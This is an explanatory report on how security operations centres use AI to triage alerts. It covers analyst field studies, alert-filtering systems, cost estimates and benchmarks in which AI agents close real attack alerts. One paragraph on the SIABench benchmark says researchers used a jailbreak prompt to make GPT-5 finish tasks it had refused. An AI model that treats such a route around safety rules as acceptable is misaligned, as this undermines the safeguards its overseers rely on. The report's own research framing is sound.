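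Many participants had used language models for writing and research, but much of what they said about triage was based on expectation. The paper's conference reviewers pointed out that its summary tables count a claim as based on experience if even one participant had relevant experience. Nearly all participants recommended letting models look up an organisation's own documents before answering, but only one reported doing so.

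### What analysts do with AI at work

Records of analysts' work mostly match their stated preference for help over automation. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts worked in the Irish and Canadian security operations centres of eSentire, a cybersecurity company, according to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*. In Ndichu and colleagues' summary of the results, 31% of queries were about understanding, analysing or writing computer commands, 22% were about writing and editing text, and 41% of interactions were one-off conversations. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and gather context, and kept high-stakes decisions for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that published the research, likewise reports in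 *AI cybersecurity study* that analysts preferred to get evidence and context for their own decisions.

A log of questions can't show how much the answers influenced those decisions. Suppose an analyst asks what a suspicious command does, and the model wrongly describes it as routine maintenance. The analyst may close the alert because of that answer, but the query still counts as a request for help with a command. CSIRO plans to follow up with two years of data and to compare the logs with analysts' own accounts, which could help show how much the answers influenced decisions.

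At the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues worked, an AI agent proposed a verdict and a course of action for each alert. In 34 of the 108 tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action without replacing it, though they usually kept most of the agent's text. Of those 34 tickets, 24 were for alerts the agent had labelled uncertain. In 26 tickets, analysts also removed the agent's expressions of doubt before filing the report. The analysts used the agent to investigate alerts but made the judgements themselves.

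The analysts were less inclined to overrule the agent when it called an alert harmless. Judging from the published counts, the final reports kept all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, and the analysts may have examined each one carefully. But no independent analyst rechecked them, and any missed attack would most likely be among them. Only a controlled trial with known answers could measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict when one's own examination would have shown it to be wrong.

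Analysts also came to rely on the agent. In 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent it no messages after the opening request. During the last four weeks of the period, it handled 47.9% of the SOC's tickets, and one analyst said they no longer worked tickets without it. Banstola and colleagues found signs that analysts were still vigilant. One, for example, asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the agent had invented it. But managers had given access only to more experienced analysts, so that errors would be less likely to slip through, and newcomers might be less careful.

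The screenshots that convinced analysts prove that the agent consulted a source and show what the source contained, but they can't show whether the agent drew the right conclusion or missed a search it should have made.

Speed is part of the agent's appeal. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe how the two embedded researchers worked eight tickets both with and without an early version before offering it to colleagues. The tickets took them a total of 105 minutes without the agent and 68 minutes with it. This result is only a rough guide, because they were testing their own tool and whichever method came second benefited from what they had learned the first time.

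*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a second field study, in which two doctoral students joined a multinational company's SOC remotely between July and November 2025 and built AI tools with its staff. One tool wrote search queries for the company's logs. Its first version relied mostly on examples from a supplier's website, and analysts disliked the generic and sometimes invented values it produced. They used it more after the researchers added examples from the analysts' own work and a separate box for pasting in logs.

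Hahn and colleagues write that analysts treated the AI's output as provisional. Before relying on it, they considered whether they could check it quickly, whether similar inputs gave consistent results, and whether it saved more work than it created. One new recruit, however, regularly began investigations with a tool that suggested the root cause of an alert. This could be a good way to learn, but it could also steer an inexperienced analyst towards the wrong explanation from the start. The researchers did not measure how often the tool was right.

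Company rules, rather than distrust, limited another tool. It was supposed to find computers that had stopped reporting to the security system, which required it to fetch data from internal systems by itself. The company's AI governance team had not approved that access and still did not approve it after further discussions. Analysts kept using the tool but had to supply the data by hand.

### Sound judgement or a lag behind better tools?

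Practitioners' caution could be a sensible response to unreliable tools. Two-thirds of SANS respondents had seen AI mislead their team, and the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed at least 40% of attack-related alerts. A missed attack can also do far more harm than an unnecessary escalation. Improving the models will not automatically give them local information, such as the fact that a large night-time transfer is a backup or that students at a particular university often set up network tunnels. Thurner and colleagues expect such organisational problems to outlast the weaknesses of current models.

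The caution could also reflect experience with tools that are now outdated. Singh and colleagues studied GPT-4, a model from 2023, and Darktrace surveyed its respondents in late 2025. Thurner and colleagues began their interviews in January 2025 and report all 25 together, so an opinion from then counts as much as one from April 2026. Even the two SANS surveys, published in June and July 2026, came out before the leading models of late 2026.

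The field studies used especially modest models because both organisations wanted to keep sensitive data on systems they controlled. The multinational's tools ran on Mistral 7B, a small model, using only part of one graphics processor. The university's agent mostly used a model with 30 billion parameters on a single machine inside the SOC. A stronger model might avoid some of the errors analysts saw, but an organisation that keeps its data in-house may be unable to use one.

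Security teams are giving AI more responsibility despite their caution. In the SANS AI survey, the most common use of AI was detecting unusual activity in 2025 and investigating incidents in 2026, at 47%. In 2026, 39% used AI for automated incident response. Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed said competition left them little choice. Among organisations that assess the AI risks of outside suppliers, 47% trust suppliers to manage those risks without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier.

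Both explanations are plausible, and which one fits better depends on the decision. Scepticism about using AI to write reports and gather evidence has faded where analysts could check the results and found them useful. It is harder to judge from experience whether AI closes alerts correctly. A newer model may well deserve more trust than practitioners give it, but a team that doesn't track recall can't tell. If such a team switches to a better model, it will notice clearer reports and faster investigations within days, but it won't learn whether the model misses fewer attacks unless someone looks for missed attacks.

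## How much of the alert volume can AI handle?

AI can now examine nearly every alert in some SOCs, and the best-documented live system closed 61% of alerts before an analyst saw them. Such percentages depend on the stage at which alerts are counted, because other software has usually merged or discarded much of the data before it reaches the AI.

### How layers reduce the volume

Detection rules filter out more events than any other step. A rule like the one that flagged the accountant's login from Brazil picks out only a few log entries. *From 2.1 Billion Events to 10 Incidents* (Velraj, 2025) describes this filtering at Elisity, a network security company that records billions of events a week.

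Running a language model over every event would be expensive. Suppliers charge by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. If each of 2.1 billion events took up 100 tokens and a million tokens cost $3, reading them all once would cost $630,000. Reading them this way would also achieve little, because a log entry rarely means much in isolation. A rule can compare the entry with stored records of past activity at almost no cost.

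Software next groups the alerts by removing duplicates and merging related ones, so that five alerts about the accountant's mailbox become one case. *CT0* (2026) tested a security model on a public collection of alerts from simulated networks. It started with 1.59 million alerts and combined those that came from the same machine and the same rule within five minutes, which left 47,064 groups. Linked alerts can also expose attacks that analysts would overlook in any single alert, according to an argument cited in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025).

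A trained classifier then scores what remains, and the SOC either closes those with low scores or puts them at the bottom of the queue. A bad ranking can be worse than a random one, as in the *CT0* test. The queue had room for about a quarter of the groups, so a random draw would have included about a quarter of the attack groups. The model's ranking included only 6.0% of them, while a simple ranking by alert counts included 42.4%. The model had seen little more than each alert's name and a rough count, which was evidently too little to rank the groups well.

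An AI agent investigates the alerts that the classifier doesn't settle, and people handle the rest. The software company Elastic runs most of these layers in its own SOC, which handles tens of thousands of alerts a month. For an alert about a login, up to 16 fixed database queries check whether the network address belongs to the company. If one finds a match, the system closes the alert without using a language model. Elastic prefers queries wherever they are enough because they are fast, give consistent results and can't invent facts.

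If no query settles the alert, further queries collect background from more than 20 sources, and an agent gives a first verdict. The system closes the alert only if the agent is highly confident that it is a false positive. Otherwise, specialist agents gather evidence on areas such as Windows computers or cloud accounts. A final agent, which cannot run searches, reads their reports and gives a verdict. It can also close the alert if it is confident that it is a false positive.

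Each layer can filter out real attacks as well as noise, and the losses add up. If three layers each pass on 95% of the real attacks they receive and make their mistakes independently, only about 86% of attacks reach a person.

### AACT, a classifier that learns from analysts

AACT (Automated Alert Classification and Triage), the system that closed 61% of alerts in Sophos's monitoring service, predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation into an alert. Turcotte and colleagues started with 1.2 million alerts from six months, of which analysts had investigated 161,886. They removed the alerts that an earlier version of AACT had closed, so that the model would not learn from its own decisions, and trained it on the remaining 474,034.

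The model relies mainly on how analysts treated similar alerts over the past day, week and month. For the accountant's login, its inputs would include how often analysts had investigated unusual-country alerts at her company and at Sophos's other customers, how they had treated other alerts involving her account, and how recently the same kind of alert had appeared. The inputs would not include her calendar. A method called gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, turns the inputs into a score. AACT closes alerts that score below a threshold and ranks the others for analysts.

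The model's inputs update as analysts work, so it can adjust to a new wave of attacks without retraining. It scores 300 alerts a minute.

AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months of live use. It wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation. Sophos estimates this rate by having analysts review a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed, but Turcotte and colleagues don't report the sample's size. If analysts investigate 13% of alerts, as in the original data, that rate would mean about 5,700 wrong closures in six months. Across all of Sophos's customers, the average was less than one wrong closure per customer per week.

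Analysts can still catch an attack after one of its alerts is wrongly closed if the attack sets off other alerts. Turcotte and colleagues report that this happened in all but two cases, and they attribute both exceptions to analysts' labelling mistakes. Attacks that trigger few alerts leave fewer chances to catch them. At the supercomputing center, two of the three attacks in the later data triggered only 13 alerts in total.

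The 61% might not hold at another SOC. On the 474,034 alerts left for training, AACT could remove only 34% at a miss rate of 1.5%, because the easiest alerts were already gone. On the public collection that *CT0* also used, AACT removed 95% of alerts but missed 9% of attack alerts. Sophos's filters had not screened that collection, so there was much more to remove. Even a simple rule based on each alert type's past record removed as many alerts, and it missed 12% of attack alerts.

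Newer classifiers read the alert's contents as well. *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes a fairly small language model that the security company CrowdStrike trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the company's test on real alerts from Windows computers, the model could close 64.8% of false positives at 98% precision, compared with 21.8% for a version that gave its verdict directly. It was right 82.6% of the time overall, while leading general-purpose models scored between 55% and 71%.

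The 98% precision figure means that two in every hundred alerts the model closed in the test were real threats. Real threats are much rarer on a live queue, so they would make up a smaller share of closed alerts there even if the model were no better at recognising them.

### CORTEX, a team of agents

AACT never looks for new evidence, so it can't find out that the accountant is on holiday. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) at George Mason University and the security company Fluency Security built CORTEX, which can search for evidence and divides the work among several AI agents.

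In CORTEX, an orchestrator manages the process, and a second agent decides which of seven investigation procedures fit the alert. Other agents carry out those procedures by querying the SIEM and records of users and machines. One procedure checks for logins more than 500 miles apart with too little time to travel between them. A final agent compares the findings and writes a report. If any procedure leads to a recommendation to escalate, CORTEX escalates the alert, so one reassuring result is less likely to cancel out a worrying one.

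Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with single agents on records of investigations from real companies. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

| System | F1 on alerts that need action | False-positive rate | Tokens per alert | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent without search tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 28 seconds |
| One agent with search tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 45 seconds |
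| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 152 seconds |

CORTEX did better than the single agent with search tools but used nearly six times as many tokens. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from dividing the work, from the extra tokens or from the detailed procedures.

Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but give no figure for it, so CORTEX's miss rate is unknown. Its F1 score of 0.78 is compatible with any recall from 64% upwards, so it could have missed up to 36% of the alerts that needed action. Their definition of the false-positive rate is also confusing. Read literally, it describes alerts that the system wrongly dismissed, which would make the 14.2% a measure of misses.

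Dividing the work among specialist agents need not cost more than using one general agent. In *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, Jewitt compares specialists that follow fixed steps with a general agent that chooses among 14 sets of instructions. Investigating a Windows alert took the specialists about 113,000 tokens and cost $0.69, while the general agent used 649,000 tokens and cost $3.42. In a smaller test on four Mac alerts, the general agent called the language model 12 times per alert and the specialist four times. Each call resends the conversation so far, so an agent that takes longer to decide what to do next adds to the cost of every later call. Jewitt measured cost and consistency but did not test which design reached the right verdict more often.

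### How many analysts would a SOC need?

How much these layers might save the imaginary SOC with 10,000 alerts a day depends heavily on how long a person needs for each alert. At Sophos, nine in ten alerts took between one and 16 minutes to triage. Elastic says a complex manual investigation takes 30 minutes or more. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports an average of 75 minutes, based on a survey of 250 professionals for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs.

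The calculation below makes these assumptions:

- An analyst spends 1,320 hours a year on alerts, or six hours a day for 220 days.
- An ordinary alert takes a person 10 minutes, and one that the AI agent escalates takes 30.
- Grouping and fixed queries remove half of the alerts.
- A classifier closes 61% of the remainder, as AACT did.
- An AI agent investigates what is left at $0.69 per alert and passes 20% to people.

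The $0.69 is Elastic's 2026 cost for a Windows alert, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and including platform charges.

| Layers in use | Alerts reaching people per day | Hours of human work per day | Analysts needed | AI agent's cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10,000 | 1,667 | 461 | $0 |
| Grouping and fixed queries | 5,000 | 833 | 230 | $0 |
| Classifier added | 1,950 | 325 | 90 | $0 |
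| AI agent added | 390 | 195 | 54 | about $491,000 |

The agent examines 1,950 alerts a day, using about 220 million tokens. It costs about as much per year as five analysts, assuming $100,000 per analyst, and saves the work of 36. Even if it investigated all 10,000 daily alerts, it would cost about $2.5 million a year.

The number of analysts depends much more on what the agent escalates. If it escalated 40% of alerts instead of 20%, the SOC would need 108 analysts, more than it needed without the agent, because escalated alerts take three times as long in this example. At 20%, 18 analysts would be enough if the agent's evidence cut the time for each escalation to 10 minutes.

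Hardly any SOC employs 461 analysts. Most cope by leaving some alerts unexamined, and IT-Online reports that organisations in the Prophet survey left 28% unexamined on average. AI may help them examine more alerts without reducing their staff. In the same survey, 72% of organisations using AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, but only 18% had cut it by more than half.

None of these figures shows whether the day's one real attack is among the 390 alerts that reach a person.

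### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppliers' figures from live use often have the same gap. Stellar Cyber, which sells a platform for SOCs, announced in August 2026 that its AI had analysed 138,475 alerts during customer trials, closing 64% as false positives, escalating 15% as real threats and marking the rest as informational. According to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, the trials covered 124 days and the results came from reports customers submitted at the end. The company calls the study independent but doesn't say in its announcement who carried it out.

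An AI could reach the 99.7% agreement rate with analysts and still miss most attacks. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 alerts come from real attacks. Analysts recognise six of them, and the AI recognises three of those six and no others. The two also disagree about 200 harmless alerts. They agree on 99.8% of all alerts, nearly all of them harmless, but the AI has missed seven of the ten attacks. Four of those misses count as agreement because the analysts missed them too. To find the other three, someone would have to review the 203 disagreements.

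Agreement also means less if analysts see the AI's answer before giving their own. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*, the product's manual, says the system classifies alerts before people review them, so a busy analyst may accept a verdict that looks reasonable. The announcement doesn't say whether analysts in the trials judged the alerts independently. It also doesn't explain how the agreement rate treats alerts the system finds inconclusive, which Stellar Cyber tells users to review themselves.

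Even the number of alerts is uncertain. ThreatCluster's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI Achieves 99.7% Accuracy in Security Alerts*, an automated news summary, gives 8,047 closures and 1,875 escalations. Those counts match the 64% and 15% only if the AI made about 12,500 decisions, a small fraction of 138,475. An automated summary is weak evidence, but the claimed savings also suggest the smaller number. Stellar Cyber says the AI did as much work as 1.5 analysts do in a year. If that covers all the trials together, and an analyst spends 1,320 hours a year on alerts as assumed above, closing 64% of 138,475 alerts saved only about 80 seconds per closure. With 8,047 closures, each would have saved about 15 minutes, which is closer to Elastic's estimate of 15 minutes or more for alerts that its first agent closes.

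Rapid7 uses the word "alert" even more loosely. It applies its 99.93% closure rate for harmless alerts to nearly 5 trillion alerts a week, or about 8 million a second. These can hardly be items that an analyst might otherwise open, so the closure rate can't show how much human work the AI replaces.

Elastic gives a fuller account of its own SOC, but its main figure is also an agreement rate. The "accuracy" it reports, which rose from 60% to 92%, is how often the AI's verdict matched the reason an analyst chose when closing the case. The AI now reads analysts' earlier decisions about the same detection rule and is told to treat them as the truth. This helps it learn what is normal at Elastic but can also teach it to repeat the analysts' mistakes. Elastic has since added a button that closes a case and records the AI as correct in one click, which makes agreeing easier than disagreeing.

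Elastic has been more cautious about removing people altogether. Its SOC lets AI close 12% of cases on its own, according to the title of a later post by Elastic's Maggie Musquez.

### What limits scale now

AI is still too expensive to use for reading every log entry, but cost is no longer the main obstacle to investigating every alert. Nichols, an Elastic executive, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that more efficient models had made it possible to review every alert and give each one a confidence score.

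An AI's lack of knowledge about the organisation is harder to fix. Elastic raised its agreement rate from 60% to 92% without changing models, by giving the agents the instructions its engineers had written for each detection rule, details of employees' jobs and departure dates, and 30 days of closed cases. Before that, the AI's summaries were wrong so often that analysts stopped reading them. Some of the improvement may come from imitating analysts, but a fact such as someone's job title can settle an alert that even a stronger model could only guess about without it.

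An organisation also has to connect its AI to that information. Elastic could draw on more than 20 sources because it had already brought them together on its own platform. The multinational that Hahn and colleagues studied would not let one of its AI tools fetch any internal data. Turcotte and colleagues note that analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks often can't see how a customer's business works.

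The tightest limit is probably the number of people available to review the AI's work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports on a survey by Strike48, a security startup, of 534 security and IT leaders. In 47% of teams, people carry out the actions themselves or approve them in advance, while 30% give agents high or full autonomy. An agent can finish an investigation in three minutes at night, but a result that needs approval may wait until morning. Some SOCs are shifting staff to this work, with 42% of respondents retraining tier 1 analysts to supervise agents.

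IT Pro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* reports a finding by ExtraHop, another supplier, that 68% of threat detections still need a person to resolve them. *75 Percent Of SOC Roles Could Become 'Almost Entirely Agentic'* (Alspach, 2026) takes its title from a much bolder forecast by Nick Schneider, the head of the security company Arctic Wolf. Schneider still expects people to keep the key decisions, oversight and contact with customers. Arctic Wolf runs security operations for other companies and sells an AI platform for that work, so it has relevant experience and a reason to be optimistic.

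AI is also adding to the alert volume. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that SOC alerts related to AI rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. If such alerts keep increasing, a SOC could automate a growing share of its work and still have more alerts left for people than before.

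## How often do AI agents miss real attacks?

In ALERT-BENCH, the most direct test so far, AI agents of five common designs closed between 40% and 70% of the alerts that came from an attack. A sixth design closed only 3% with the same language model. Tsegai and colleagues built the benchmark from recorded network activity. Agents have missed far fewer attacks in some other tests, but mostly when researchers gave them the evidence that an analyst normally has to find.

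### How ALERT-BENCH works

The recordings cover four days and come from a public collection of logs with every step of a staged attack labelled. Tsegai and colleagues hid the labels from the agents and replayed the recordings into a working SIEM, whose detection rules raised alerts as they would on live data.

Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 came from the attack. The attacker set off 126 of these by guessing the names of folders on a website, and 94 by scanning for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Three came from a scan for network services, and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights. Most of the harmless alerts were about successful email logins or routine network traffic.

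An agent received one alert at a time, with no other evidence. It could search for related alerts, look up a user or network address, count alerts by type and look for unusual patterns. It then had to close or escalate the alert and explain why. This is close to a tier 1 analyst's job, except that the agent couldn't check a staff calendar or maintenance schedule, or ask a colleague.

All five designs used the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They differed in how they organised the model's reasoning and in how many searches they allowed.

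| Design | How it works | Attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and gives a verdict | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next step, with up to five searches | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
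| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 70.2% |

The figures for Self-Refine and ReAct are calculated from other counts in the paper. Using more tokens did not reduce missed attacks. Direct-Prompt used about 5,000 tokens per alert and missed the fewest attacks, while Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and missed the most. The five designs sent between 8.5% and 14.0% of alerts to people, but 18% of the alerts came from the attack, so even a perfect system would have had to send more.

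The designs often missed different alerts. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, but at least one design caught each of the other 199. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any one of them did would have missed 11.6% of attack alerts and sent 27% of all alerts to people. The model could therefore recognise most of these attack alerts, but whether it did depended largely on how the investigation went.

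These miss rates are for alerts, not attacks. All 225 alerts came from one staged attack, and even the worst design escalated 67 of them. If an attack set off only three alerts, an agent that missed 40% of alerts at random would miss all three about 6% of the time. But misses are not random, and an agent that wrongly closes one alert may well close similar ones for the same reason.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

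Tsegai and colleagues examined the searches in all 6,235 investigations. The clearest pattern was that agents treated an empty search as a sign that no attack had occurred. ReAct closed 30% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records, but 99% when none did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 28% and 80%. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that had found no records.

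A search can miss an attack because the agent searched the wrong hour or used a term that does not appear in the logs. But closing an alert after an empty search is usually right, so the habit is hard to notice. Of the 1,148 alerts the agents closed after finding nothing, 937 were harmless. Attacks are far rarer in a live queue, so the habit would look even safer there.

Further searching did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but 11.9% after two empty results. Empty results may not have caused the misses, because an attack that leaves few records may be harder to recognise. However, when they had found records, ReAct and Direct-Prompt escalated similar shares of attack alerts, 70% and 72%. ReAct did worse overall mainly because it ended up without records more often.

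Agents also did badly when they reviewed their own work. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification led agents to drop many correct escalations, and the number of attack alerts they caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed a verdict, the agent had retrieved no new records during the review and had only reinterpreted the information it already had.

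Self-review appears to work better in *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a test in which agents search logs to answer questions about attacks, but trying again without any self-criticism worked just as well. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.354 to 0.563, where 1 is perfect, when it could criticise its failed attempts and try again, up to three attempts in all. The agent also learned from the test when its answer was wrong, whereas nobody in a SOC can tell an agent that it has just closed a real attack.

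The agents in ALERT-BENCH also gathered no more evidence before closing an alert than before escalating it, and in four of the five designs they gathered less, even though a wrong closure is less likely to be corrected than a wrong escalation. Chain-of-Verification, for example, averaged 1.7 successful searches before closing an alert and 2.6 before escalating one. This is partly because the agents tended to close alerts when their searches found nothing. It is natural to keep looking after finding something suspicious, and people may do so too. The analysts whom Kersten and colleagues watched took more steps on planted attacks than on alerts in general.

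### AIDA, an investigator with a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these failures. It divides the work among four roles. They share a record of the investigation, which they can add to but not rewrite.

The investigator, called the Strategist, decides what evidence to look for. After at most five searches, it must commit to a verdict and cite the supporting records. The Executor, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the searches. It notes whether each search found records, found nothing or failed to run, so that a failed search isn't mistaken for a lack of evidence.

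The challenger, called the Adversary, then checks the verdict. It sees the alert and the evidence but not the investigator's private reasoning, because that reasoning might lead it to make the same mistake. It can point to evidence that contradicts the verdict or to a gap that could change it, but it cannot run searches itself.

The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence, then either settles the alert or asks the investigator for specific further evidence, for up to three rounds in total. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. The Judge can escalate if it has concrete evidence of malicious activity, but to close an alert it needs a positive reason to think the activity was harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. All the roles that use a language model are told to treat a wrong closure as the more serious risk, and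 the investigator and Judge are also told that a lack of related records doesn't show that an alert is harmless.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the accountant's login from Brazil was by an intruder who had stolen her password. A ReAct agent searches for other alerts from the Brazilian address and finds none. It then looks for failed logins and finds none, because the intruder had the right password. It concludes that nothing is wrong and closes the alert.

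AIDA's investigator might begin with the same two searches, but it has instructions to try another approach when searches return nothing. It looks at what the account did after the login and finds a new rule that forwards invoices to an outside address. It proposes to escalate, the challenger confirms that the forwarding rule is in the records, and the Judge agrees. If the investigator had found nothing and proposed to close the alert, the challenger could have objected that nobody had established whether the accountant was travelling, and the Judge could have asked for that evidence. None of this would help if the SIEM held no records of mailbox rules or travel.

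Tsegai and colleagues publish an example in which the investigator mistook harmless activity for an attack. An employee's account had logged in to email seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The investigator was 95% confident that this was an attack because the logins looked automated. The challenger replied that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that an email program reconnecting would leave the same pattern. The judge correctly closed the alert.

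On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Ten of its investigations of attack alerts included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the older designs.

AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to people, mainly because the test contained so many attack alerts. Only 12 of the 230 alerts it escalated were harmless, which means it escalated 1.2% of all the harmless alerts in the test. At that rate, AIDA would send people about 118 of the 10,000 alerts the imaginary SOC receives each day. AIDA cost about $0.11 per alert with GPT-4.1, so investigating every alert in that SOC would cost about $400,000 a year.

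### How much does the 3.1% prove?

The challenger and the Judge seem to have contributed little to the fall in missed attacks. In the full test, the Judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the investigator would have escalated. These decisions reduced false alarms but didn't prevent any missed attacks.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA with some of its roles removed, on 300 alerts that included 54 from the attack. The investigator alone and the full design each missed four of the attack alerts. Adding the challenger and the Judge reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as many tokens. A SOC that cares mainly about missed attacks might get most of the benefit from the investigator alone.

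The investigator's instructions may explain much of its success. They include the advice that for scans and other single-step events, the alert's own contents, such as the requested web address, may be the only evidence. This advice suits the test well because 98% of the attack alerts came from web scanning. The researchers refined the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. They don't report giving the same advice to the five older designs, so the advice and the new structure could each account for part of the improvement.

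The mix of alerts also makes high scores less impressive. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have beaten AIDA without investigating anything, missing only five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. It would do much worse on a busy public website, where broken links and mistyped addresses cause the same errors. The agents didn't know about this pattern, so their misses were real failures. But the test hardly shows whether they could tell an attack from harmless activity that sets off the same rule, which is the usual difficulty with benign triggers.

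AIDA caught only one of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning. It missed all three from the scan for network services and one of the two from the attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but an intruder with administrator rights is a far more urgent problem than someone guessing folder names on a website.

A second recorded attack tested AIDA on a wider range of activity, including password cracking, commands run remotely and data theft. Of the 337 alerts in this sample, 20 came from the attack. AIDA missed one of these and raised two false alarms. In the case it missed, the investigator searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once during a much larger scan, and the search returned only the original alert. The challenger and Judge were independent of the investigator, but they accepted the verdict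 because they had the same incomplete evidence.

Some alerts may be impossible to judge from logs alone. In three of AIDA's seven misses in the main test, the log entry differed from one produced by harmless activity only in its time and process number. Human analysts might have missed these too, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test them on the same alerts, so we don't know whether AIDA's 3.1% miss rate is better or worse than a human team's.

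### Judging evidence and finding it

Agents miss far fewer attacks when someone has already found the relevant evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a benchmark that tests triage and deeper investigation separately. For triage, an agent receives an alert and a file of the network traffic in which it arose, usually about 10,000 packets. The agent can examine the file with security tools before deciding whether the alert is real.

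The test has 135 alerts from two public datasets, 55 of which are real attacks. GPT-5 missed three of the attacks (5.5%) and raised no false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed one (1.8%) but wrongly flagged seven of the 80 harmless alerts. With so few attacks, one more miss would add almost two percentage points to either rate. GPT-5 also refused some SIABench tasks as violations of its usage policy. The researchers made it complete them with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules, but a SOC could hardly rely on this workaround.

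In SIABench's other test, an agent investigates 25 known incidents and answers 229 questions about them. Jajodia and colleagues took the incidents from websites that train junior analysts and rewrote the questions to remove hints. For example, they asked whether there was any evidence of a scan instead of asking which address carried it out. They also changed names and wording so that models would be less likely to recall published solutions. The agent plans a step, runs a tool, summarises the output and repeats until it has an answer or gives up.

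Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident, but it answered all of them in only eight of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved five incidents. One mistake often led to others. For example, if an agent couldn't extract a malicious document from recorded traffic, it couldn't answer later questions about what the document did. An agent can recognise attacks well and still fail to work out everything that happened, which a SOC needs to know before it can remove an intruder.

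Supplying evidence can also lead an agent to flag too much harmless activity. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of activity on individual computers, divided into portions that the models could read one at a time. With a compact version of the logs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all ten attacks in the triage test. But in one of the two datasets, GPT-5 also flagged 12 of 145 harmless portions, and Gemini flagged 116. The scoring favoured models that flagged many portions, because flagging any portion of an attack's logs counted as catching the attack.

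The same models struggled to identify an attacker's individual steps. In one test, Anand and colleagues asked them to find each connection that attackers had used to move to another computer. The best of five models found seven of the 19 connections, and GPT-5 found one. The models had all the relevant logs, so they didn't miss the connections because of poor searching. Noticing that something in a set of logs looks wrong is easier than picking out the entries that show what the attacker did.

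ExCyTIn-Bench requires agents to find their own evidence. Wu and colleagues simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and stored the records in 57 database tables. An agent starts with details of one alert and must find a specific fact about another, such as the account involved. It has to work out how the tables are organised while searching.

GPT-4o scored 0.459 when the database held only alerts, 0.260 when it also held the raw logs, and 0.213 with the raw logs alone. Adding the raw logs lowered the score because the agent had more irrelevant records to search. The gap is partly due to the test's design, since Wu and colleagues wrote the questions from the alert tables. But a real SIEM also holds far more records than any one investigation needs.

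*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) compared AI models' verdicts on security alerts with and without log searches. The researchers invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of logs, either from an attack on a web server or from a quiet period. Each of four small or older models judged each case 100 times. With only the alert and a brief summary of network activity, no model called the attack malicious. After searching the logs, the models called it malicious in 81% to 100% of runs and benign in at most 4%.

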